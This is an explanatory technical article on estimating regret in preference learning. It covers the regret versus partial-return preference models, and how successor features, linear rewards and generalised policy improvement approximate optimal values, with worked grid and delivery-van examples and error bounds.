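# Estimating regret in preference learning with successor features and linear rewards

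## What is regret in preference learning, and why is it expensive to compute?

Preference learning is a set of methods for learning what people want from a machine by asking them to compare examples of its behaviour. For example, a person watches two short clips of a delivery van moving through a town and picks the better one. A program uses a few hundred or a few thousand such choices to fit a reward function, which gives each step of behaviour a numerical score. Another program then looks for the behaviour that collects the most reward. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which AI companies use to tune chatbots.

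Fitting a reward function to people's choices between clips requires assuming how reward and choice are related. Most researchers assume that people tend to pick the clip with more reward. Another assumption, proposed in 2022, is that people tend to pick the clip with less regret, meaning the one closer to the best possible decisions. Regret is much harder to compute because the best decisions depend on the reward function, which the program is still learning. One remedy is to assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. The program can then compute quantities called successor features once and reuse them each time the weights change.

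### Rewards, policies and values

The usual setting is a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state after an action, a distribution over starting states, a discount factor γ and a reward function r. In state s, the agent takes action a, moves to state s′ and receives the reward r(s, a, s′). A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state.

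The return is the total reward from some moment on, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, with γ between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as the same reward now. At γ = 1, every reward counts in full. Tasks with γ = 1 usually have terminal states, which end the rewards, because the sum might otherwise grow forever.

Two functions describe how good a policy is. The state value V^π(s) is the expected return from state s when the agent follows π. The action value Q^π(s, a) is the expected return when the agent takes action a first and follows π afterwards:

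Q^π(s, a) = E[r(s, a, s′) + γV^π(s′)]

An optimal policy has a state value at least as high as any other policy's in every state. Its state and action values are V* and Q*, and V*(s) is the largest Q*(s, a) over the available actions. The optimal advantage is A*(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s). It is zero for an optimal action and negative for any other, so its magnitude is the expected return lost by choosing that action.

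Computing V* and Q* for a given reward function is called planning. A standard method for small problems is value iteration, which starts with a guess at V* and repeatedly updates every state until the values stop changing. Each update sets a state's value to the highest sum of immediate reward and next-state value that any action gives.

### From choices to a reward function

A segment σ is a short stretch of behaviour: a sequence of states and actions, with no rewards attached. Each entry in a preference dataset holds two segments of equal length and a label μ, which is (1, 0) if the person preferred the first, (0, 1) if they preferred the second, and (0.5, 0.5) if they had no preference. The program looks for the learned reward r̂ that makes these labels most probable, which is the same as minimising the cross-entropy loss:

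loss(r̂) = −Σ [μ₁ log P(σ₁ ≻ σ₂ | r̂) + μ₂ log P(σ₂ ≻ σ₁ | r̂)]

The sum runs over the dataset, and P(σ₁ ≻ σ₂ | r̂) is the probability that a person prefers σ₁ if r̂ is what they care about. If r̂ gives the person's actual choice a probability of 0.98, that choice adds about 0.02 to the loss, compared with 0.69 for a probability of 0.5.

The loss depends on P, which the preference model defines. The two main candidate models both compute P as a logistic function of the difference between two scores, where logistic(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). Economists and psychologists have long used this form to model noisy choice. A large difference makes one preference nearly certain, and a difference of zero makes both equally likely. The two models differ in the score they use.

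In the partial return model, the score is the sum of rewards collected within the segment:

P(σ₁ ≻ σ₂ | r̂) = logistic(partial return of σ₁ − partial return of σ₂)

In the regret preference model, a lower score is better, so the order of subtraction flips:

P(σ₁ ≻ σ₂ | r̂) = logistic(regret of σ₂ − regret of σ₁)

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, introduced the regret model, and the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published the paper in 2024. Their definition of a segment's regret is the sum, over its steps, of what each decision gave away:

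regret(σ) = Σₜ [V*(sₜ) − Q*(sₜ, aₜ)] = −Σₜ A*(sₜ, aₜ)

With discounting, each term also carries a factor γᵗ.

### Two walks on a grid

The formula is easier to read when transitions are deterministic, so that an action always leads to the same next state. Then Q*(sₜ, aₜ) is just rₜ + V*(sₜ₊₁), and at γ = 1 the regret of one step is V*(sₜ) − rₜ − V*(sₜ₊₁). Add up the steps and every intermediate state value appears once with a plus and once with a minus. Only the ends survive:

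regret(σ) = V*(start) − (partial return + V*(end))

Knox (2023) explains the terms in a set of slides, *Models of human preference for learning in sequential tasks*. V*(start) is the best total reward available at the start, and the bracketed term is the best total reward still available given that the segment happened. Regret is the difference between them.

Suppose each step on a grid gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches a goal. One segment shows two steps straight towards the goal, and the other shows two steps straight away from it. Both have a partial return of −2, so the partial return model gives each a probability of one half, which seems wrong for anyone who can see the goal. If the goal is d steps from the start, then V*(start) = −d. The segment heading for the goal ends at distance d − 2, so its regret is −d − (−2 − (d − 2)) = 0. The segment heading away ends at distance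 d + 2, so its regret is −d − (−2 − (d + 2)) = 4, because the agent wastes two steps and needs two more to undo them. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, report the same two values for their version of the example. The regret model then gives the segment heading for the goal a probability of logistic(4), or about 0.98.

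Cases like this are the main reason for proposing regret. Partial return doesn't measure how good the agent's position is at the start or end of a segment. In chess or football, the reward may stay constant until the game ends, so nearly every pair of mid-game segments ties. Partial return can also rank segments in the wrong order. Knox and colleagues describe a car speeding at a brick wall in a clip that stops just before impact, and another car that escapes a near-certain crash with a scrape. The scrape lowers the second car's partial return, while the first car hasn't crashed yet, so the first car scores higher. Regret includes the sharp drop in state value as the first car nears the wall, so it ranks the second clip higher.

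The two models give the same preferences in the special case where transitions are deterministic and both segments begin in the same state and run to termination. V*(start) then cancels and V*(end) is zero, which leaves only partial return.

### Good decisions with bad luck

When outcomes are random, the deterministic formula no longer measures the quality of decisions, because bad luck raises the regret even if the agent chose well. Knox and colleagues illustrate this with a gamble. From the start state, a safe action gives a reward of 0. A risky action gives a prize half the time and −10 the other half, and then the episode ends. The risky action is the right choice if the prize is 11, since its expected reward is 0.5, but the safe action is right if the prize is 9, which lowers the risky action's expected reward to −0.5.

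| Segment | Partial return, prize 11 | Regret, prize 11 | Partial return, prize 9 | Regret, prize 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe action | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Gamble, won | 11 | 0 | 9 | 0.5 |
| Gamble, lost | −10 | 0 | −10 | 0.5 |

Partial return ranks the segments in the same order in both columns, with win first, then safe, then loss. Someone who always picked the segment with the higher partial return would make the same choices whether the prize was 11 or 9, so no learner could tell from those choices whether to gamble. Noisy choices would help, because how often a person picks each segment depends on the size of the difference. The deterministic formula has the same problem. At a prize of 11, it assigns the lost gamble a regret of 10.5, although gambling was correct. The general definition uses Q*, which averages over chance outcomes, so its ranking changes exactly when the correct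 decision changes.

People may not judge this way. The regret model assumes that they can recognise optimal behaviour, which gets less plausible as tasks get harder, and that they favour a sound decision even when it turns out badly. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge by either the decision or its outcome, depending on their training and how the question is put. They suggest that for people who judge by outcomes, the deterministic formula may be the better model even in tasks that involve chance.

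### What perfect data would reveal

Knox and colleagues also prove that the regret preference model is identifiable in every MDP, with or without noise in the choices. A preference model is identifiable if unlimited data generated by it would let a learner recover a reward function and discount factor with the same set of optimal policies as the true ones. Requiring the exact reward function would be too strict, since doubling every reward, for example, leaves the optimal policies unchanged. Unlimited data means that every possible pair of segments of the chosen length appears infinitely often.

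The proof starts from the fact that a segment's regret is never negative, and is zero exactly when every action in the segment is optimal. With unlimited data and no restriction on the reward function, any reward that minimises the loss must reproduce the true preference probability for every pair of segments. The segment with lower regret is always preferred with probability above one half, so these probabilities determine how the segments are ordered by regret. The learned and true rewards therefore give the same ordering, and the same segments have zero regret under both. Those segments determine which actions are optimal in each state. A policy is optimal exactly when it uses only those actions, so the two rewards have the same optimal policies.

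(There is a slip in the paper's printed definition of an optimal segment, which starts counting at step 1 and so skips the first action. The proof needs it to start at step 0, as the sum for regret does.)

The guarantee is about the information in the data. It assumes endless comparisons, exact regret, and an unrestricted choice of reward function, none of which a practical learner has. But partial return fails even under these ideal conditions, and one of its failures matters a good deal in practice.

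Adding a constant c to the reward for every transition raises the partial return of a segment with n steps by c × n. Both segments in a pair have n steps, so the difference between their partial returns stays the same, and so does every preference probability. This also holds with discounting, because the two segments still gain equal amounts. Under the partial return model, a reward function and its shifted copy are therefore equivalent, whether or not preferences are noisy.

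The shift is harmless in some tasks. If all episodes last equally long, or none ever ends, it changes the return of every policy by the same amount, so the best policy stays best. But many tasks end when the agent succeeds or fails, and in those a positive constant rewards longer episodes while a negative one penalizes them. In the grid, with a goal five steps away and a reward of −1 per step, walking straight to the goal earns −5 and taking longer earns less. If we add 2 to every reward, walking straight to the goal earns 5, but wandering for a hundred steps earns 100. The best policy is now to avoid the goal, even though all partial-return preferences between equal-length segments are unchanged.

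Regret does change under the shifted reward. With γ just under 1 to keep the values finite, the best an agent can do is collect +1 forever, so any step that stays out of the goal is optimal. If neither walk enters the goal, both now have zero regret, and the predicted preference for the walk towards the goal falls from about 0.98 to 0.5. If people choose that walk in the data, the learner has a reason to reject the shift.

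One workaround for partial return is to fix the reward after termination at zero and include segments that end early, padded with steps in which nothing happens. Adding a constant to the other rewards then changes the predicted preferences. Knox and colleagues call the fix imperfect because it assumes that people place no value on the time after an episode. That assumption may be wrong if finishing early frees the van for another paid delivery. Other researchers have normalised the learned reward, penalised large weights, or forced every episode to the same length, usually without discussing what such a choice implies about the behaviour people want.

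Single-step segments, which are usual in chatbot training, create another problem. Their partial return is just the immediate reward, so γ drops out of the formula and the choices give no information about how much future rewards should count.

### A planning problem inside every update

Regret takes more computation than partial return. To score a three-step segment by partial return, a program evaluates r̂, the current estimate of the reward, three times and adds the results. To score it by regret, the program needs the optimal value functions V* and Q* for r̂. (It can't compute them for the true reward, which is unknown.) Learning often makes thousands of small adjustments to r̂, and each one can change which policy is optimal, and with it the regret of every segment in the dataset.

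Optimal values computed for one version of r̂ can't be reused after r̂ changes. If an early version gives +1 per step on the grid and the next gives −1, the early optimal values describe an agent that wanders forever, and they are useless for judging how many steps a segment wastes on the way to the goal. To compute exact regret, the program therefore has to solve the MDP again for V* and Q* after every update to r̂, before it can recompute the regrets and the loss and make the next update. Knox lists this repeated planning as the regret model's main downside.

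The structure was familiar from inverse reinforcement learning, which Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define as inferring an agent's reward function from its policy or observed behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning uses demonstrations rather than comparisons, but its early algorithms have the same loop. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) first find reward weights under which the expert beats all the policies found so far by the widest margin. They then compute the optimal policy for those weights, add it to the collection, and repeat. Each pass therefore requires solving a complete planning problem. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a survey, reports that searching through candidate rewards scales poorly because testing each one requires solving an MDP for its optimal value function.

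Abbeel and Ng's loop needs few passes; their convergence plots on a grid of 128 by 128 cells cover only 30. Gradient-based preference learning needs far more. Knox and colleagues trained their regret-based learner, which uses an approximation, for 5,000 passes over the data. Computing exact regret would have required solving at least 5,000 planning problems for each learned reward. Their main synthetic experiment covered 100 small grid worlds, seven dataset sizes and two kinds of labelling, which makes 1,400 learned rewards and about seven million planning problems. Each problem is quick to solve on a grid of a hundred cells, so the total might be tolerable. In a large environment, where the agent has to discover good behaviour by trial and error, solving a single one can be a research project. According to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the computation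 needed for each pass can, in the worst case, grow exponentially with the length of the task.

One way to reduce the computation is to solve the inner problem only partially. Zeng and Garcia (2022), in *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, replace the nested loops with a single loop in which each step of policy improvement is followed by one step of reward adjustment. With preferences, one can also learn the optimal advantage or the policy directly, without first learning a reward function. Many researchers still use partial return, and *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) cites its greater simplicity and the amount of work already built on it as reasons for its continued appeal.

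Knox and colleagues do not think the difficulty of computing regret justifies staying with the partial return model, since inverse reinforcement learning began with the same problem and has advanced a lot. But for their own experiments, they still needed a way to approximate V* and Q* with little computation each time r̂ changed.

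## How does a linear reward make a policy's value quick to recompute?

Knox and colleagues made regret affordable by restricting the form of the reward. They describe each transition with a short vector of numbers, the reward features φ, and assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of those numbers:

r(s, a, s′) = φ(s, a, s′)·w = φ₁w₁ + φ₂w₂ + … + φ_d w_d

For a delivery van, the features might be the fuel used and the coins collected on each step. Each weight in w is the reward for one unit of a feature. A step that burns one unit of fuel and picks up one coin has φ = (1, 1), so with w = (−1, 2) its reward is −1 + 2 = 1. The features stay fixed during learning, so the program only has to find the d weights.

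Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016) point out in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* that the formula fits any reward function if one of the features is the reward itself. But computing that feature requires already knowing the reward. In preference learning, somebody has to choose the features first and hope that some fixed set of weights on them matches what people want. The linear assumption fails if the reward depends non-linearly on those features.

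### Taking the weights out of the sum

Take any fixed policy π. Let φ₀ be the features of the transition that follows action a in state s, φ₁ the features of the next transition, and so on. The action value is the expected return:

Q^π(s, a) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Replace each reward with its weighted sum of features:

Q^π(s, a) = E[φ₀·w + γφ₁·w + γ²φ₂·w + …]

The same w appears in every term, so it factors out of the sum:

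Q^π(s, a) = E[(φ₀ + γφ₁ + γ²φ₂ + …)·w]

The weights are constants, whatever happens to the agent, so they also come out of the expectation:

Q^π(s, a) = E[φ₀ + γφ₁ + γ²φ₂ + …]·w = ψ^π(s, a)·w

The vector ψ^π(s, a) holds the successor features of action a in state s under policy π. Each entry is the expected discounted total of one feature, such as the fuel the van will burn from now on.

The derivation is exact. ψ depends on the features, the discount factor, the policy and the environment's transition probabilities, but not on w. When the weights change, the old ψ is still correct, and computing the new value takes only d multiplications and a few additions. A change in the environment, such as a road closure that alters the van's future fuel use, requires computing ψ again.

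### A van with three routes

Suppose the van starts at A, where it can drive directly to its destination or take a detour through B and pick up a coin. At B it can finish the trip or take a long scenic road with another coin on it.

| State | Action | Leads to | φ = (fuel, coins) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | direct | end | (1, 0) |
| A | detour | B | (1, 1) |
| B | finish | end | (1, 0) |
| B | scenic | end | (4, 1) |

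There is no discounting, so successor features are simple totals of the features. The weights are w = (−1, c), so each unit of fuel reduces the reward by 1 and each coin adds c. Policy 1 takes the direct route from A and would finish if it were at B. Policy 2 takes the detour and then finishes. Policy 3 takes the detour and then the scenic road, so its total from A is (1, 1) + (4, 1) = (5, 2). The last three columns below are dot products of ψ at A with the weights.

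| Policy | ψ at A | Value at c = 0 | Value at c = 2 | Value at c = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: direct | (1, 0) | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 2: detour, finish | (2, 1) | −2 | 0 | 3 |
| 3: detour, scenic | (5, 2) | −5 | −1 | 5 |

We can fill in a column for another coin price without driving or simulating the routes again. At c = 10, for example, policy 3 is worth −5 + 20 = 15.

### Computing ψ

Successor features satisfy a Bellman equation, which relates the total from one step to the total from the next:

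ψ^π(s, a) = E[φ(s, a, s′) + γψ^π(s′, a′)]

Here a′ is the action the policy takes in s′, and ψ is zero once the episode has ended. This is the usual equation for action values, with features in place of rewards. Each entry of ψ is therefore the action value in an imaginary task where the reward is that feature alone. In the fuel task, the van gets a reward of 1 for each unit of fuel it burns, and a policy's value is the amount of fuel it is expected to use.

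Learning ψ therefore requires only policy evaluation, the standard task of computing a given policy's value, once per feature. Policy evaluation is easier than planning because it doesn't involve searching for the best action. In a small MDP with known transition probabilities, it means solving a set of linear equations, one for each state-action pair. The coefficients are the same for every feature, so most of the computation for fuel can be reused for coins.

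When the transition probabilities are unknown, the agent can learn ψ from experience. After each transition it nudges its estimate towards the features it has just observed plus its own estimate for what comes next:

ψ̂(s, a) ← ψ̂(s, a) + η[φ(s, a, s′) + γψ̂(s′, a′) − ψ̂(s, a)]

The step size η sets how far the estimate moves. This update is temporal difference learning, a common way to learn values, except that the quantity in square brackets is a vector. Each observed transition updates the totals for all features at once, so ten features don't require ten times as much driving.

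Errors in the estimates affect the values in proportion to the weights. If ψ̂ is too high by 0.1 coins, the value is too high by 0.2 at c = 2 and by 0.5 at c = 5.

Like returns, feature totals can be infinite at γ = 1 if a policy never reaches a terminal state. A discount factor below 1 or a limit on the number of steps avoids this.

### From actions to states

Regret subtracts an action value from a state value at every step, so the program needs successor features for both. A policy's state value is the average of its action values, weighted by how likely the policy is to choose each action:

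V^π(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) Q^π(s, a) = Σₐ π(a|s) [ψ^π(s, a)·w]

The weights factor out of this sum too, which leaves V^π(s) = ψ^π(s)·w, with

ψ^π(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) ψ^π(s, a)

If the policy always takes the same action in a state, the state version is the ψ of that action. Suppose instead that at A the van goes direct or takes the detour with equal probability, and that it always finishes from B. The policy's successor features at A are then the average of (1, 0) and (2, 1), which is (1.5, 0.5). At c = 5 its value there is −1.5 + 2.5 = 1, the average of the two routes' values, −1 and 3.

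Policies 1 and 2 have the same successor features for every action in every state. For example, ψ(A, detour) is the total if the van takes the detour now and follows the policy afterwards. Both policies finish the same way from B, so both give (1, 1) + (1, 0) = (2, 1), even though policy 1 never takes the detour. Only the state version distinguishes the two policies, and only at A, where they choose different actions.

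### Counting visits to states

The idea behind successor features goes back to Dayan (1993), *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*, which proposed describing each state by the states that tend to follow it, so that a learner would treat two states as similar if they led to similar futures. This description, called the successor representation, gives the expected discounted number of future visits to every state when the agent starts from a given state and follows a given policy. Multiplying the visits to each state by the reward there and summing gives the policy's value from the starting state.

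*Predictive representations* (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024), a review of this family of methods, illustrates the visit counts with a small maze. From the agent's position, the expected discounted number of visits to one cell on the shortest path to the goal is 0.16 if the agent moves at random and 0.66 if it follows the optimal policy. Cells off that path get no visits under the optimal policy. The maze and starting point are the same in both cases, so the whole table of visits changes only because the policy does.

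The successor representation is the special case of successor features in which every transition has its own feature. These features are "one-hot", meaning that the entry for the transition that occurs is 1 and all the others are 0. The weights are then a table of rewards, and ψ counts how often each transition will occur. The van has four transitions, so its one-hot weights, in the order of the table above, are (−1, c − 1, −1, c − 4). Policy 3 uses the second and fourth transitions once each, so its ψ at A is (0, 1, 0, 1) and its value is (c − 1) + (c − 4) = 2c − 5, the same as in the two-feature version.

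With one-hot features, any reward function on a finite set of transitions is linear, so assuming linearity excludes none of them. The drawback is the size of the table that stores a policy's visits. *Grid Cells as Spectral Successor Features* (2026) notes that a table covering actions as well as states needs an entry for every pair of state-action pairs, which does not scale to large or continuous state spaces. A grid of 100 cells with four actions has 400 state-action pairs, so the table has 160,000 entries for each policy. Knox and colleagues use a grid of this size for their delivery task, but the rewards come from only six things: two kinds of road surface, coins, roadblocks, the destination and a sheep that the van should not hit. With one feature for each, a policy needs at most 2,400 numbers.

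One-hot features also make learning from preferences harder, because the program would have to learn a separate reward for every transition. It could not use a person's choice about a coin in one street to learn about a coin in the next.

### The same sum in inverse reinforcement learning

Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning arrived at feature totals while working on a different problem. To infer rewards in state spaces too large for a table, Ng and Russell wrote the reward as a weighted sum of fixed functions of the state in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). A given policy's value is then the weighted sum of its values for each function alone, with the same weights. Because this value is linear in the weights, they could search for suitable weights with linear programming, a standard and fast method of optimisation.

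Abbeel and Ng averaged the totals over the starting states to get a single vector for the whole policy, which they called its feature expectations, μ(π). The policy's average value is w·μ(π). If the van always starts at A, policy 2 has μ = (2, 1). If it starts at B half the time, μ is the average of (2, 1) and (1, 0).

If two policies' feature expectations are within a distance ε of each other, their values differ by at most ε for any weight vector of length 1 or less. A learner can therefore do nearly as well as an expert by matching the expert's feature expectations, without knowing the expert's reward weights. Estimating regret also requires the values of individual states, because a segment can pass through any state, and an average over starting states doesn't give the value of a particular one.

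Brantley, Mehri and Gordon (2021), in *Successor Feature Sets*, point out that successor features are feature expectations written as a function of the starting state. They give the example of a maze where each cell's features are the red, green and blue components of its colour. If the policy is always to move left, a cell's successor features mix its own colour with the colours to its left. On a map of the maze, the colours look smeared to the right until they reach a wall.

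Barreto and colleagues introduced the name "successor features" in 2016. They acknowledged that the decomposition had appeared before under other names, and presented theirs as an extension of Dayan's idea to general features and continuous spaces. They were interested in transfer, which means reusing what an agent learned on one task in another. One of their examples is a producer with a stable production line and fluctuating prices. The policy determines how much of each good the producer makes, and the prices are the weights, so when prices change, recomputing the policy's value takes only a new dot product.

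Preference learning has the same structure, but here the weights change because the program keeps revising its guess about the person's wishes, which stay fixed. Each of the thousands of updates to r̂ changes the weights but leaves a given policy's successor features the same.

### The best policy changes with the weights

This gives only the value of a fixed policy, but computing regret requires V* and Q*, the values of the best policy for the current weights. In the van example, policy 1 is best when a coin is worth less than 1, policy 2 when it is worth between 1 and 3, and policy 3 when it is worth more than 3. The best value from A is −1 at c = 0, 0 at c = 2 and 5 at c = 5, and no single row of the table contains all three values.

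No fixed ψ could produce the optimal values, because they aren't linear in the weights. At c = 2.5, halfway between 0 and 5, policy 2 is worth 0.5, which is halfway between its values of −2 and 3. The best achievable value at c = 2.5 is also 0.5, but the best values at c = 0 and c = 5 are −1 and 5, and halfway between those is 2. The derivation of ψ·w relied on sums and averages, which allow the weights to be factored out. Optimal values also involve a maximum over actions, and which action is best depends on w.

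Carvalho and colleagues describe the old policy's recomputed value as typically a good first guess after the reward changes, but it can be a bad guess when estimating regret. Suppose c = 5 and a person watches the van take the detour and then finish. The best plan from A is worth 5 and this trip earned 3, so the trip's regret is 2. If the program used policy 2's values in place of the optimal ones, it would compute a regret of 0, because the van did exactly what policy 2 does. With policy 1's values, the detour looks like a gain of 4 over going direct, so the program would compute a regret of −4, although true regret is never negative. Policy 3's values give the correct regret of 2, because policy 3 is the best policy at c = 5. But at c = 2, where detour-then-finish is the best trip, they give it a regret of −1 instead of 0. Since the weights keep changing during learning, the program needs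 successor features from more than one policy.

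## How can optimal values be estimated for new reward weights without planning again?

For a fixed policy, value is linear in the reward weights. The optimal value is the largest of these linear values:

V*(s) = max over all π of ψ^π(s)·w

In a finite MDP, we only need to take the maximum over deterministic policies, which always take the same action in a given state, because for any given weights at least one of them is optimal. For the van at A, three policies are enough, so V*(A) is the largest of −1, c − 2 and 2c − 5.

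V*(A) is flat in the coin price c up to c = 1, rises with slope 1 up to c = 3, and has slope 2 from there on. The slope is the number of coins the best policy collects, which never falls as the coin price rises. V* is therefore convex and piecewise linear in the weights. The same holds for any number of features, because V* is then still a maximum of finitely many linear functions.

Brantley and colleagues describe the geometry using successor features. For one state, the ψ vectors of all possible policies, including policies that randomise, form a convex region. A weight vector is a direction, and V* measures how far the region extends in that direction. The furthest point is always reached at a corner, so V* can be computed from the corners alone. In their example of a 3-by-3 grid with two features, the region for one state has five corners, so five policies are enough to give V* there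 for any weights on the two features.

A program that knew all the corners for every state would never have to plan again, but finding them is usually out of the question. A grid of 100 cells with four actions has 4¹⁰⁰ deterministic policies, or about 10⁶⁰. According to Brantley and colleagues, an exact description of the regions can grow faster than exponentially with the number of steps the agent looks ahead. The practical alternative is to store a small policy set, π₁ to π_n, and take the maximum over that:

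V̂(s) = maxᵢ ψ^πᵢ(s)·w

Q̂(s, a) = maxᵢ ψ^πᵢ(s, a)·w

When the weights change, each estimate takes n dot products. If the successor features are exact, V̂ and Q̂ are never too high, because a maximum over some policies can't exceed the maximum over all of them.

Convexity also gives an upper limit. Between two weight vectors with known optimal values, V* can't rise above the straight line that joins them.

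### Combining stored policies

A policy set can also be used to choose actions. Generalised policy improvement (GPI), which Barreto and colleagues introduced, takes the action with the highest Q̂ in each state. The resulting policy can be better than every policy in the set.

Suppose the program has stored only policies 1 and 2, and coins are worth 5. At A, the detour has Q̂ = 3 and going direct has Q̂ = −1, so the GPI policy takes the detour. At B, finishing is worth −1. Taking the scenic road uses 4 units of fuel and earns a coin, for a value of 1, so the GPI policy takes the scenic road. These two choices make up policy 3, which the program has not stored. Policy 3 earns 5 from A, while the better stored policy earns 3.

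Barreto and colleagues' first theorem guarantees that this never backfires. If the stored action values are exact, then for every state and action

Q^GPI(s, a) ≥ maxᵢ Q^πᵢ(s, a)

The proof starts with the state s′ reached by taking action a in state s. There, the GPI policy picks the action with the highest Q̂, which is at least the value of continuing with any stored policy. So if we take a, then one GPI action, and use Q̂ to estimate the value from that action onward, the total is at least Q̂(s, a). We can repeat the argument with two GPI actions, then three, and so on. The total never falls, and in the limit it equals the value of taking a and then following the GPI policy forever.

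The theorem also covers approximate values. If every stored action value is within ε of its true value, the GPI policy's value is at most 2ε/(1 − γ) below that of the best stored policy. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, the shortfall could be as large as 20.

GPI doesn't always find the best policy. Suppose c = 1.5 and the program has stored only policy 3. It calculates a value of −2 for the detour, because policy 3 would go on to take the scenic road, and −1 for the direct route, so it chooses the direct route. The best plan is to take the detour and then finish, which has a value of −0.5.

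Three quantities are easy to confuse here, and they always come in the same order:

V̂(s) ≤ V^GPI(s) ≤ V*(s)

V̂ is the highest value of any stored policy in that state. Barreto and colleagues point out that it generally isn't the value function of any single policy, since different policies may have the highest value in different states. V^GPI is the expected return from following the GPI policy. It is the better estimate of V*, but the GPI policy has no stored successor features and can change whenever the weights change, so computing V^GPI requires a new round of policy evaluation after each update. A regret estimate that needs only dot products therefore uses V̂ and Q̂.

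Most experiments on GPI measure how well the GPI policy acts, not how close V̂ is to V*. In one of Barreto and colleagues' tests, an agent moved through four rooms collecting objects whose rewards changed every 20,000 steps, across 250 tasks. With GPI it earned more than twice as much on average as an earlier method for reusing policies, which in turn earned about twice as much as learning each task from scratch. In another test, an agent trained to move a simulated robot arm to 4 of 12 targets also got better at reaching the other 8. These are good results for transfer, but V̂ could still have been well below V* in both tests.

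### How far the stored values can fall short

Barreto and colleagues' second theorem compares the GPI policy with the best possible one. Suppose each stored policy π_j is optimal for some weights w_j, and let φ_max be the length of the longest feature vector. Then for new weights w,

Q*(s, a) − Q^GPI(s, a) ≤ 2/(1 − γ) · (φ_max · min_j ‖w − w_j‖ + ε)

So the GPI policy does well if the program has already solved a task with similar weights. As stated, the theorem doesn't help with regret, because it is about Q^GPI, which can be much higher than Q̂. We instead need a lemma in the paper's supplement that bounds each stored policy's loss individually.

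Let δ be the largest change in the reward of any single transition when the weights change from w_j to w. Over a discounted future, the return of any policy then changes by at most δ + γδ + γ²δ + …, which is δ/(1 − γ). This gives two inequalities:

V* under w ≤ V* under w_j + δ/(1 − γ)

V^π_j under w ≥ V^π_j under w_j − δ/(1 − γ)

Since π_j is optimal for w_j, the first terms on the right-hand sides are equal. Under w, then, the stored policy's value is at most 2δ/(1 − γ) below V*. The lemma gives the same bound for action values. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, δ is at most φ_max · ‖w − w_j‖, and we can use whichever stored policy gives the smallest bound. With exact successor features, V̂ and Q̂ are both too low by at most

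B = 2φ_max · min_j ‖w − w_j‖ / (1 − γ)

This is the second theorem's bound without its ε term. The theorem's proof derives the bound from the lemma using a single stored policy, so the bound does not account for any improvement the GPI policy gets from combining several.

The factor 2/(1 − γ) is 20 at γ = 0.9 and 2,000 at γ = 0.999. With φ_max = 1 and a stored weight vector only 0.01 from the new one, the bound at γ = 0.999 is still 20. A regret difference of 4 makes a preference 98% certain, so a bound of 20 has little practical use. At γ = 1, there is no finite bound unless the task has a limited length.

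The bound can be loose, as the van example shows. Policy 2 is optimal for coin prices from 1 to 3, so the nearest such price to c = 5 is 3. A trip has at most two steps, so 2 replaces 1/(1 − γ). The longest feature vector is (4, 1), with a length of about 4.1, and the distance between the weights is 2, which gives a bound of about 33. If we use δ directly, which is 2 because a step collects at most one coin, the bound falls to 8, still four times the actual shortfall of 2 at A.

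We can tighten the bound a little without more planning. A policy that is optimal for w_j is also optimal for every positive multiple of w_j, so we can measure the distance to the nearest multiple instead of to w_j itself. This helps in preference learning, where the length of w determines how noisy the predicted choices are and can change a lot during training while the best policy stays the same.

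### What happens to regret

The estimated regret of one step is V̂(s) − Q̂(s, a), and both terms may be too low. The estimate is too small if V̂ is too low and too large if Q̂ is too low, so the errors partly cancel. In the worst case, only one term is wrong and the estimate is off by up to B in either direction. This calculation doesn't rule out a negative estimate.

The table shows the van at c = 5 when the policy set contains only policies 1 and 2.

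| Step | V* | Q* | Regret | V̂ | Q̂ | Estimated regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct at A | 5 | −1 | 6 | 3 | −1 | 4 |
| Detour at A | 5 | 5 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Finish at B | 1 | −1 | 2 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Scenic at B | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 | −2 |

Both stored policies would finish from B, so V̂(B) is −1. But Q̂ includes one step on the scenic road before the stored policy takes over, so the scenic road's estimated regret is −2, which is impossible because regret can't be negative. The estimate for the detour is right because V̂ and Q̂ are both too low by 2 and the errors cancel.

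These errors change the predicted preferences. Someone who compares the detour at A with finishing at B should prefer the detour with probability logistic(2), or 0.88, but the estimates give logistic(0), or 0.50. If the person chooses the detour, the true weights incur a loss of 0.69 instead of 0.13, and the excess loss can wrongly push the learner away from them. Adding policy 3 to the set raises V̂ to 5 at A and 1 at B, and Q̂ for the detour to 5, which makes every entry in the table correct.

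For longer segments the errors need not pile up. When transitions are deterministic, all stored policies agree on what an action does immediately, so Q̂(s, a) is r + γV̂(s′). Let e(s) = V*(s) − V̂(s) be the shortfall in state s. At γ = 1, the shortfalls at the intermediate states cancel, just as the state values did in the formula for deterministic regret:

estimated regret = true regret + e(end) − e(start)

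A segment looks better than it was if it starts in a state where the policy set's best value falls short of the optimal value, and worse if it ends in such a state. Going direct from A starts with a shortfall of 2 and ends the trip, where there is no shortfall, so the estimated regret is 2 too low. If two segments start in the same state, the shortfall there also cancels out when they are compared, so only the shortfalls at their end states can bias the comparison.

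Random transitions add another error. Q̂ uses one stored policy, chosen before the outcome is known, but the best stored policy may depend on the outcome. This lowers Q̂ and raises the estimated regret, and the effect can accumulate over a long segment.

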